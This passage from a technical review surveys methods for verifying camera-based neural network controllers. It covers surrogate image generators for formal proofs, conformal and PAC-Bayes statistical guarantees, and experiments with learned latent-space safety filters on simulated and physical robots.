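In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) extended the GAN approach to a car with an emergency brake. As the car approaches a stationary vehicle, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances of 0 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

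When Cai and colleagues tracked the car one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m away that was barely moving. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but that is enough to overlap the neighbouring cell, so the next step has to allow for a car anywhere in that neighbouring cell. Rounding to whole cells also restores any speed the car has lost. In the analysis, the car therefore advances a whole cell per step and covers 60 m in 5 s, although a real car at that speed would stop within 3 cm.

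Cai and colleagues joined copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network covering up to three steps, so that they could round less often. They proved 2,669 cells safe this way. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 stayed undecided. Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz reduced the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, because the car moved further between roundings, but it also increased the number of cells with failures by 4.4 per cent. A larger proved region can therefore result from an easier calculation, without the car being any safer.

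### A verifier built on a stochastic world model

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a procedure that decides the undecided cells. The procedure also works with a new kind of surrogate, which only generates the image for a given state. Known equations compute the car's next state, whereas the world models in the first section predict it.

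For colour images, the surrogate has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90°. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's height adjusts its appearance. The data consist of 13,056 frames from 240 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 s. During verification, the sun may jump to a different height at every step, so the proof also covers image sequences that no real camera would record.

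The procedure divides the starting states into the same 10,000 cells and then works through each one:

1. It simulates 5,000 random starts, with random latent values. If any run ends in a collision, it marks the whole cell as failing, although some states in the cell may be safe.
2. For every other cell, it bounds the images, the braking commands and the next states, and repeats this step by step. The cell is safe if the car's highest possible speed reaches zero before its lowest possible distance does.
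3. If the bounds are too loose, it tightens them and splits the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 in three cases). All of them must pass.
4. It analyses several steps at once for the parts that still fail, much as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Finally, it works backwards from a collision to find the states that could still lead to one in the remaining time. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step do not overlap these states, the cell is safe.

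| Images and surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The times are not directly comparable, because the hardware differed and Cai and colleagues give the 374 hours for a 10 Hz version of the car. The backward step contributed most, deciding 3,774 of the safe cells for grey images and 4,216 for colour. Analysing several steps at once decided only three cells in total. On the colour version, the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

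Most of the failures would occur under any controller. The car's maximum deceleration b is 7.93 m/s², so its stopping distance from speed v is at least v²/(2b), and about 32 per cent of the starting states are too close to the obstacle for it to stop. These states form the unsafe set that reachability analysis would compute. The verifier found failures in about 35 per cent of the cells, and part of the difference comes from the verifier marking whole cells as failing. The camera-based controller therefore brakes almost as well as the physics allows, at least with the generated images.

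A more accurate perception network can be harder to verify. On the colour world model, a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters had an average distance error of 0.384 m, and the procedure verified 120 cells in 10 GPU-hours. An attention network with 1.73 million parameters had an average error of 0.166 m, but the procedure verified 10 cells in the same time. Attention is also harder to bound than convolution at equal size. For a small attention network about as accurate as the convolutional one, the procedure verified 55 cells.

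Rounding leaves a small gap in these proofs. The bounding software uses 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for every rounding error.

### One image for each state

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a surrogate without latent variables, which produces exactly one 96 × 96 grey image for each state. They argue that a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images the camera would never produce. With the same verifier, their surrogate gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN.

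Training rewards the surrogate for matching both the pixels and the controller's response. The simulated mountain car, which has to build up speed to climb a hill, strayed from its true path by 3.05 per cent of the state range when training rewarded only matching the pixels, and by 0.07 per cent when it rewarded both. However, the surrogate is tailored to one controller, and a retrained controller might respond to details that the surrogate draws badly.

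Geng and colleagues also choose more carefully how to split undecided cells. If simulations suggest that a cell contains both safe and failing states, they cut it along the predicted boundary. Otherwise, they try halving it along each state variable, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. They then cut along the variable with the largest total. For a cart that balances a pole, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole falls within the time covered, but it changes every later image and thus the controller's actions. A rule based only on the safety margin rarely split this variable and left 63 per cent of the starting states undecided.

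| System | Variables in the starting set | Time limit on a CPU | Undecided when splitting every variable | Undecided with action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 800 s | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 80.6% | 55.6% |

The decided states include those where the verifier proved that the system violates its requirement. All the proofs cover 20 steps, which is 0.4 s for the cart and pole and 2 s for the braking car. The car's starting set is small, with distances of 6 to 8 m and speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s. The method can handle four variables, but over much shorter times and narrower ranges than in the emergency-braking study.

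### Images from geometry

Estornell and colleagues cut the scene into separate pieces, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and calculate from the state how far each piece rotates and shifts, so they need no learned generator. As an arm swings from 40° to 45°, its edge may pass over a pixel and change the pixel's colour. An existing tool, DeepG, finds one straight line that stays above the pixel's value over the whole range of angles and another that stays below it. The method then layers the pieces back into a full image and passes these limits through the controller and the equations of motion.

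The resulting sets contain every state the system can reach, provided the scene consists of those pieces moving in those ways. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a double pendulum, using colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding the largest images took 4 s for the pendulum, 17 s for the cart and 26 s for the double pendulum. The limits stayed useful for several steps but loosened over time. The tests measured how tight the limits were, but not what share of starting states was safe.

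NNLander-VeriF, an earlier verifier for aircraft landing, also derives its images from geometry. According to Estornell and colleagues, it turns a continuous range of camera positions and angles into exact limits on the image, but the only change it allows is a rotation combined with a shift. That suits a runway seen from a descending aircraft better than a scene in which several objects move independently.

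### Part proof, part sampling

Checking every starting state is expensive, so Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, check a random sample. For each sampled state, a verifier tries to prove that the controller stays safe for K steps under every image its GAN can draw. If V of N samples pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

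V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 samples. If all of them passed, the formula would guarantee 97 per cent safety at 95 per cent confidence. The binomial formula in the second section would give 99.85 per cent from the same result, so the method could offer stronger guarantees without more computation.

The method explicitly assumes that, for every real camera image, the GAN can generate one that differs by at most ε. The verifier widens each generated image by ε in every direction, so the proof also applies to the real system.

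Training also uses the same bounds. The controller starts as a copy of one that already drives well. Further training rewards it for staying close to that controller and for keeping its possible future positions in a narrow band. The training set gradually fills with the starting states hardest to verify, and the number of steps K increases in stages.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on aircraft taxiing, a simulated car and a physical car at one-tenth scale, using 8 × 16 greyscale images in all three. The safety bounds were clearly higher than those of three other training methods, and the new controllers drove about as well. For the physical car, they adapted the simulated car's image generator using only 400 labelled photographs, so there is little evidence that it can produce every image the car's camera might capture.

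### Does the proof apply to the camera?

A proof over generated images applies to a real camera only if the camera's images stay within the generated set, which can be very small. The emergency-braking result with no undecided cells uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, whose four latent variables follow standard normal distributions. The verification covers only latent values within 0.01 of zero. In about four of every billion random draws, all four values fall in that range, so the proof probably covers little more than one image per distance.

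The grey GAN's images also resemble real ones poorly, scoring 0.449 on a similarity measure where identical images score 1. A colour GAN scored 0.489 and the colour world model 0.823, but the comparison favours the world model because the test frames came from the same set of drives as its training data. The only complete verification therefore uses a much less faithful surrogate than the unfinished verification does.

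Katz and colleagues measured the gap by using a verifier to find the closest image their generator could draw to each training image. This showed that one generator had stopped drawing the centre-line dashes. But all the training images came from a 200 m stretch of one runway, and the proof does not include the measured distances. The theorem by Ma and colleagues shows how to include these distances, but their paper gives no value for ε. The largest gap in a data set would not be a safe value, as with the camera errors in the third section. Geng and colleagues measured average errors in the controller's actions, which cannot support a worst-case proof either.

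Physical latent variables make it easier to judge which conditions a proof covers. If a proof covers sun heights from 0 to 90°, an engineer can tell that it does not cover fog or a dirty lens. A range of 0.01 on a GAN's latent variable does not correspond to any known conditions. Still, Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models only on simulated frames, and no theorem bounds the difference between the models' images and a real camera's. Geometric models have a similar problem outside simple drawings, because shadows and reflections do not move with the objects that cause them.

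In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a surrogate still holds in a new environment. Their surrogate gives a range, estimated from data, for the probability of each possible misreading in each region of states, and contains no images. A program finds the highest failure probability consistent with these ranges. The team then collects more data in the new environment and calculates how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within the ranges.

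Suppose the proof covers misreading rates of 2 to 6 per cent, and 4 out of 100 images from the new environment are misread. If we assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely, there is a 68 per cent chance that the true rate is within that range. The chance is above 99 per cent with 40 misreadings in 1,000 images, and below 1 per cent with 80 in 1,000. The final guarantee includes both a confidence level and a safety rate, for example 99 per cent confidence that the robot is safe in at least 95 per cent of runs. This is weaker than a proof for every image, but it can be checked where the robot will work. Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

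### No grasping, pushing or touching

The closed-loop studies cover aircraft on runways, cars, a farm robot, pendulums and carts. None involves a robot that grasps, pushes or touches anything, and only Ma and colleagues used a physical machine, a model car.

Computing time is one reason. The emergency-braking analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours for two state variables. Adding two more at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 10,000 and bring the total to about 10 million GPU-hours. Adaptive splitting reduces this total, but it still left more than half of the four-variable braking problem undecided. The arm and loose object in the previous section would be a much larger problem, with 26 variables.

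The surrogate would also have to draw the object from every side, including when the gripper hides part of it. The images in these studies are too coarse to show contact. If an image 32 pixels wide spans 60 cm of table, each pixel covers about 2 cm, but the force limits in the previous section can depend on differences of less than a millimetre.

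## Statistical guarantees from held-out data

Statistical methods measure a system's errors on recorded data and bound how often a future error will be larger, so they do not need a description of every image a camera could return. The first section showed how conformal calibration does this for a single decision. But a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a run, so small error rates add up. Its decisions also determine which images it sees next, and those images may not resemble the recorded data.

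### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a calibrated limit on a robot's prediction error holds on 99 per cent of steps. Over a run of 40 steps, the probability that the error exceeds the limit at least once can be as high as 40 per cent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). To keep that probability at or below 5 per cent for the whole run, an engineer can allow 0.05/40, or 0.125 per cent, at each step.

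The union bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. If they were independent, the permitted rate per step would be 0.128 per cent, so the bound would be only slightly stricter than necessary. It is more conservative when errors cluster. For example, if low sun spoils ten images in a row, the bound counts ten failures although only one run is affected.

As the first section explained, a low error rate requires many calibration points. At a rate of 0.125 per cent, a finite limit requires at least 799. Conformal calibration sets the limit at the recorded error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1) × (1 − 0.00125) rounded up, where n is the number of recorded errors. With fewer than 799 errors, this rank is larger than n and the limit is infinite. With exactly 799, the limit is the largest recorded error, so one blurred frame can determine it.

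Each run can instead be treated as a single data point, recording only its largest error. A 5 per cent rate then needs 19 runs. At 40 steps each, they contain 760 steps, so the amount of data is about the same. This version requires whole runs to be exchangeable but makes no assumption about the steps within them.

### Planning with a calibrated world model

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the step-by-step version in SLS², a planner that works from images. SLS² is named after system level synthesis (SLS), a method that plans a trajectory together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it.

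SLS² starts with a world model that predicts the next latent state. For each calibration step, the prediction error e is the difference between the encoding of the next real image and the prediction. The method then finds a threshold q for

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q,

where the matrix Σ describes how large the errors usually are in each direction. The inequality describes an ellipsoid that should contain the next error. If a plan has T steps and may fail with probability δ, conformal calibration sets q for a rate of δ/T per step.

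The planner then computes how far these errors could push the robot off its plan. Suppose each step adds an error of at most 1 cm. Without feedback, the robot could be 10 cm off after ten steps. If the controller removes half of the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 2 cm, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is less than 2 after any number of steps. The states within this distance of the plan form a tube. SLS² computes such tubes in the latent space and chooses the plan and the feedback together.

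The tube must also stay inside a learned safe region. A classifier gives safer latent states higher scores. Nath and colleagues calibrated its threshold on images of constraint violations, so that the classifier recognises a new violation with a chosen probability. The score along the plan must exceed this threshold by enough to allow for the tube's width. The tube must also stay within an ellipsoid that contains 90 per cent of the calibration states, which keeps the robot close to familiar states.

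This method is a form of reachability analysis that uses a measured error in place of a physical limit on the disturbance. Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent state stays inside the tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ, if each new error is exchangeable with the calibration errors. The proof treats the world model as linear near the plan. It also does not account for the classifier's errors, so a robot can stay inside its tube and still violate the physical constraint.

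The guarantee in the experiments was weaker than the theorem allows. The robot replanned at every step, and each guarantee covered only the 5 or 10 steps of its plan. Nath and colleagues calibrated with error rates of 10 per cent on two tasks and 40 per cent on the third, a rope task. If these rates apply to a whole plan, the tubes for the rope task hold with a guaranteed probability of only 60 per cent. If they apply to single steps, they add up to 100 per cent or more over ten steps, which leaves no guarantee. The calibration data also came from the rollouts used to train the world model. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the measured errors may be too small.

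### What the constrained tests found

Nath and colleagues tested the constraints in simulation, with 35 random start-goal pairs per task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to keep its second joint out of a band of angles. In Cube, an arm had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope over a bump without touching it. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the constraint.

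| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent HJ filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes greatly reduced violations on Cube and Rope, where a planner that treated its predictions as correct often broke the constraint. They also reduced performance somewhat on Rope, where SLS² reached the goal in 89 per cent of runs and the unconstrained planner reached it in all of them. Even 35 runs without a violation cannot rule out a true violation rate of 8 per cent.

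On the Rope task, the HJ filter did worse than no filter. It is a latent safety filter like the one in the first section. Nath and colleagues attribute the result to a value function that failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained the filter themselves, so the result doesn't show that latent reachability must fail on such tasks.

These tests include few of the difficulties of contact. Each Cube run starts with the cube already in the gripper, so the arm never has to grasp it. The task with the most contact is Push-T, in which a round pusher repeatedly makes and breaks contact with a T-shaped block as it slides the block to a target. Nath and colleagues tested the planner on Push-T only without its safety constraints. It succeeded in 52 per cent of runs, compared with at most 3 per cent for three other world-model planners. They also tested only the unconstrained planner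 in the hardware trials, in which two real arms moved a rope.

Speed is another obstacle to using SLS² on hardware. It needed 0.36 s per step on Cube and 0.65 s on Rope, but the training data for both tasks have a new frame every 0.05 s.

### A measured error limit without a conformal guarantee

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same planning method to robots with known equations of motion. A network reduces each image to a few numbers that should depend linearly on the robot's true state. A polynomial then gives the largest expected error at each state. It is fitted to lie above most of the errors measured in a calibration set with known states.

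The limit can therefore vary from place to place, unlike the single ε of the measurement-robust filter in the third section. In a simulated car park, an overhead camera's view of the middle is blocked. The planner steers the car around this area because poor measurements there would widen the tube.

The polynomial has no finite-sample guarantee, but it can easily be tested. With 50 calibration points, it exceeded the true error at 91.4 per cent of 500 test states. With 500 points, this coverage rose to 99 per cent, and 1,500 points did not improve it. Even if the true coverage were exactly 99 per cent, the union bound over the car's 30 steps would guarantee only that the polynomial exceeded the error at every step in at least 70 per cent of runs. The car violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent of 750 simulated runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for a controller that planned as if its measurements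 were perfect.

Leeman and colleagues also drove a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, past office furniture using its onboard camera. It avoided every obstacle in three runs, but three runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 63 per cent. Their largest example is a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables performing a backflip. It uses no camera, and the model covers only the airborne part of the flip.

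### What an average miss rate can hide

A conformal threshold limits how many hazards a filter misses but not how many safe actions it refuses, so a filter could meet the limit by refusing every action. Mootz and colleagues measured refusals of safe actions in the simulated ball maze from the first section. The maze contains one randomly placed block, which the robot can see only in its camera images. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the action or while braking afterwards.

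The fiber defect from the third section would be hard to use here because it requires the true state. An image encoder also maps almost every recorded image to a different latent state, so the data contain no exact matches. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe actions and no hazards, another contains 50 safe actions and one hazard, and a third contains 10 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60 per cent, because 60 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the second and third cells to refuse all 21 hazards, so it also refuses those 60 safe actions. The general theorem is that any such filter that refuses every recorded hazard must also refuse a share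 of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

The overlap depends on cell size. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so it can refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap implies.

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders, each with a classifier calibrated to miss 2 per cent of hazards. They drew one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes because hazards from the same episode may resemble one another. With 598 hazards, the rule in the first section sets each encoder's threshold at its 11th smallest score.

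| Encoder | Overlap | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters missed about 2 per cent of hazards, as expected from the theorem, but the two based on world models missed many more of the hazards caused by the block. Every encoder directly receives the ball's position and speed, which contain most of the information about the walls, so good results near the walls can hide the fact that a filter hardly responds to the block.

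Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position made the action hazardous in only one. The filter on the world model without safety labels always gave the same result for both scenes, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The filter on the separate encoder was correct for both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs.

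Calibrating on block hazards alone would lower the miss rate for those hazards to 2 per cent with any encoder. A filter that cannot detect the block could reach that rate only by refusing actions wherever a block might be, so it would refuse even more actions.

Refusals can also keep the robot from reaching its goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the filter on the separate encoder, it still reached 72 per cent, while wall contacts fell to 6 per cent and block contacts to 1 per cent. With the other two filters, wall contacts were at most 1 per cent and block contacts at most 3 per cent, but the planner reached only 39 and 32 per cent of its goals. These filters stopped the planner in most of the other episodes.

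### Calibration from runs that a person stopped

Labels can come from a person instead of a formula or a simulator. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings of a robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. The method then marks every state within a distance r of any error state as suspect.

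To choose r, the method measures the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, r is the 21st smallest of these distances, since 26 × 0.8 is 20.8, which is rounded up. The suspect region then contains a new error state with probability at least 80 per cent. Feldman and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds even though the same 25 states define both the region and its size. The lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with 25 states is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Holding back 10 of them for calibration would raise this minimum to 1/11, or 9 per cent.

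This guarantee applies to a whole run without a union bound. Every unsafe run contains its own error state, so a warning system that covers this state warns by the time the run reaches it. A warning at the moment of a crash is too late to prevent it, so the person has to stop runs early or mark a state from a few steps before the failure.

Feldman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated quadcopter that had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52 per cent of runs. At a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, at most 10.4 per cent of runs (0.2 × 52) should crash without a warning. None of 50 test runs did. They also tested a policy that uses images to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted level with each of four ways of compressing the images, but the number of false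 alarms varied. With so few flights, principal component analysis, a simple linear method, produced fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image network.

### A filter changes its own data

The guarantees above assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data. A safety filter can break this assumption by changing where the robot goes. Suppose an engineer calibrates a camera on drives in which a careful driver always stops the cart 2 m from the wall. A filter based on these data then lets the cart come within 1.1 m of the wall, where the engineer has no record of the camera's errors. Recalibrating on the new drives would move the filter's threshold and change the cart's positions again.

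Feldman and colleagues measured the effect on the simulated quadcopter by changing its planner to avoid a region with a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent. Collisions fell from 52 to 32 per cent of runs but stayed above the expected level, because the quadcopter now hit the corners of obstacles just outside the region. The region had covered at least 90 per cent of the original policy's errors on average, but it covered almost none of the new policy's errors because the new policy stayed out of it.

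One remedy is to leave the robot's behaviour unchanged until the first warning. Up to that point, the states come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the guarantee on missed warnings holds. When a planned path entered the region, Feldman and colleagues switched to a backup policy that steered the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight. The collision rate fell to 14 per cent. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the switch, and they call the resulting safety level heuristic.

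SLS² instead keeps the robot close to states in its calibration data, and uncertainty-aware latent filters similarly treat unfamiliar latent states as failures. This excludes states about which the data contain no information, but it does not restore exchangeability, because a planner can still favour familiar states where the model is too optimistic. When Nath and colleagues added the ellipsoid to their planner without tubes, the share of safe runs rose from 25 to 31 per cent on Cube but fell from 78 to 69 per cent on Rope.

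If engineers know how far the distribution can shift, they can add an allowance for it. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states. With N calibration states, the miss rate is at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

For N = 25 and ε = 5 per cent, a shift of d = 0.1 raises the limit to 23 per cent. Engineers rarely know d before deployment, but the formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. This is also why the variety of the calibration data matters. When Feldman and colleagues collected errors from only one side of the room, the system missed many more errors on the other side. When a quarter of the starts came from that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent for every mixture they tested.

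The maze experiment has the same weakness, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions rather than the planner's. The low contact rates with the separate encoder are evidence that the filter still works in that maze, but they do not follow from the theorem.

### Adjusting the threshold during a run

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold whenever its predictions turn out too optimistic, and it does not assume exchangeability. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applied it to latent HJ filters.

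Their filter predicts the safety value of each proposed action and subtracts an allowance based on its past errors. One step later, it computes an updated value from the new image. If this is below the predicted value minus the allowance, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates its working error rate αₜ by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target rate, λ is the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a larger allowance and a more cautious filter.

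With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, and a step without one raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is an error. If αₜ falls close to zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the filter switches to its safe policy. The error rate after T steps therefore exceeds α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ).

If αₜ starts at 0.2, this is 17/T, so the excess can be up to 17 percentage points after 100 steps but only 2.8 after 600. The result holds for any sequence of states, including one that the filter has changed.

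The guarantee allows errors on a fifth of all steps and does not restrict when they happen, so a robot could make many errors in a row after hours without one. It covers the learned safety value, not physical safety. If the encoder cannot detect an obstacle, the predicted and updated values can agree perfectly while the robot drives into it.

Huriot and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, with 16 runs of about 600 steps in each setting. Under random changes to speed and steering that were absent from training, the learned value was below the required level on 17.8 steps per run without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with an adaptive one. The gain from adaptation was larger in a harder simulation, where a car drove to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The learned value was negative on 140 of 1,000 steps with the fixed threshold and on 20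 to 54 with the adaptive one, depending on α. The car reached about six goals per run without a filter and about one with either threshold, so most of the loss in performance comes from the underlying filter rather than the adaptation.

### Bounds on the finished policy

Feedback causes no difficulty if the data consist of complete runs of the finished system, including its filter, in randomly drawn environments. The data then include the filter's effect on the robot's path. Lin and Bansal's simulated runs in the second section work this way. If 59 runs contain no failure, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 5 per cent. If someone later changes the threshold, the test has to start again.

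*PAC-Bayes* bounds allow engineers to use the same environments for training and for the guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The policy must be random: at the start of each run, the robot draws the weights of its neural network from a distribution Q. Before looking at the data, the engineers fix another distribution, P. After training in N environments, with confidence 1 − δ,

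true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the training data can be used to choose Q.

Suppose a camera-based policy fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 training environments, with KL = 10 and δ = 0.01. The second term is 9.7 per cent, so the true failure rate is at most 14.7 per cent. With 10,000 environments and the same training failure rate and KL, the limit falls to 8.2 per cent. A separate test would need extra environments. If the policy failed in 50 of 1,000 new ones, the formula of Ma and colleagues in the previous section would give a limit of 10.1 per cent.

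The bound needs no model of the camera or of contact, because it uses only the outcome of each run. In principle, it could cover a robot that grasps objects from images, with a dropped object or an excessive force counted as a failure. Modern networks are so large that the bound can be loose. If training moves the weights so far that KL reaches 1,000, the second term for 1,000 environments is 71 per cent. Engineers can reduce KL by pretraining the network on separate data and centring P on the result, or by training only a small part of the network.

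The bound also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments. Using thousands of environments is practical in simulation but not in real homes, and a bound from simulated kitchens does not cover the difference between simulated and real kitchens. The bound is an average over environments, so a failure rate of 5 per cent could mean that the robot always fails in one kitchen out of twenty.

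## Experiments with learned safety filters on images

A latent safety filter applies the safety Bellman equation to a learned model of camera images. The solution applies to that model rather than the physical robot, so evidence that these filters work has to come from trials. The first trials were encouraging, but later ones showed several ways a filter can fail.

### How the filter is built

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy describe the design in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The design starts with a world model trained on recorded images and actions. For the bag of sweets, they recorded 1,300 short runs: 1,000 with random motions, 150 in which a person grasped the bag without a spill, and 150 in which the sweets fell out. The world model can only predict failures that resemble something in its data, so some of the recordings have to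 show failures. A pre-trained vision network, DINOv2, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A second network predicts the numbers for the next image from those for the last three images and the robot's actions.

Next comes the failure classifier, which replaces the margin function. People label each recorded image as safe or failed, and a network ℓ(z) learns to give safe latent states a score of at least δ and failed ones a score of at most −δ. For each image, the training penalty is

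max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} if safe, and max{0, δ + ℓ(z)} if failed.

Only the sign of the score has a clear meaning, so a bag about to spill can receive the same score as one lying flat on the table.

A latent state with 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers is far too large for a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates the value function. The training software encodes a recorded image and runs the world model forward from there without new images, a process researchers call imagination, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more. One network learns the value of each latent state from the discounted Bellman equation, and another learns the safest action. In the car test described below, each imagined run lasted at most 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

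If the world model's predictions are random, the learned equation uses the average value of the next states, whereas reachability analysis uses the value under the worst disturbance. The filter is therefore less cautious than reachability analysis, even if training works perfectly. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy mention that taking the worst of several predictions would make the filter more cautious.

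At run time, the filter applies the switching rule from the first section to the predicted latent state and uses the learned safest action as its backup. The threshold is above zero (0.3 for the bag of sweets) to allow for learning errors and delays.

### Three tests of the original filter

The simulated car from the second section has an exact grid solution, which makes it possible to check the value function directly. The filter received an image of the scene and the car's heading, and it learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a network that received the true state. It wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe, and the true-state network 1.1 per cent. But its policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, and the true-state policy from 246. (An earlier version of the paper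 gave slightly lower figures for the true-state network, including the 244 starts in the second section.)

So using images reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, where the data covered every manoeuvre. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter not cautious enough.

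The second test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, the failure classifier reacted only at the end, when the blocks had fallen. The value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent, and the arm lifted the green block in all the others. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. At a risk limit of 10 per cent, blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs. At a limit of 5 per cent, blocks fell in 22 per cent of runs, but the arm failed to finish in another 70 per cent.

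The hardware test used the bag of sweets. The policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end with the opening sealed, so its training data contained no spills. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs alone and in 4 of 15 with the filter. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24 per cent of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often lost about 85 per cent. A better policy, which grasped the bag in the middle, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

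Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy then replayed a known unsafe lift with other bags. The filter prevented a spill with green and purple bags of the same brand, and with a black cloth on the table, although it had been trained only on a red bag on bare wood. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the pre-trained vision network represents the bags as similar, but that the prediction network has no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

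A new safety rule, such as not letting the bag touch a cup, would require a new value function. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest training one value function that takes the rule as an input, so that users could change the rule without retraining.

### Hazards that the camera does not show

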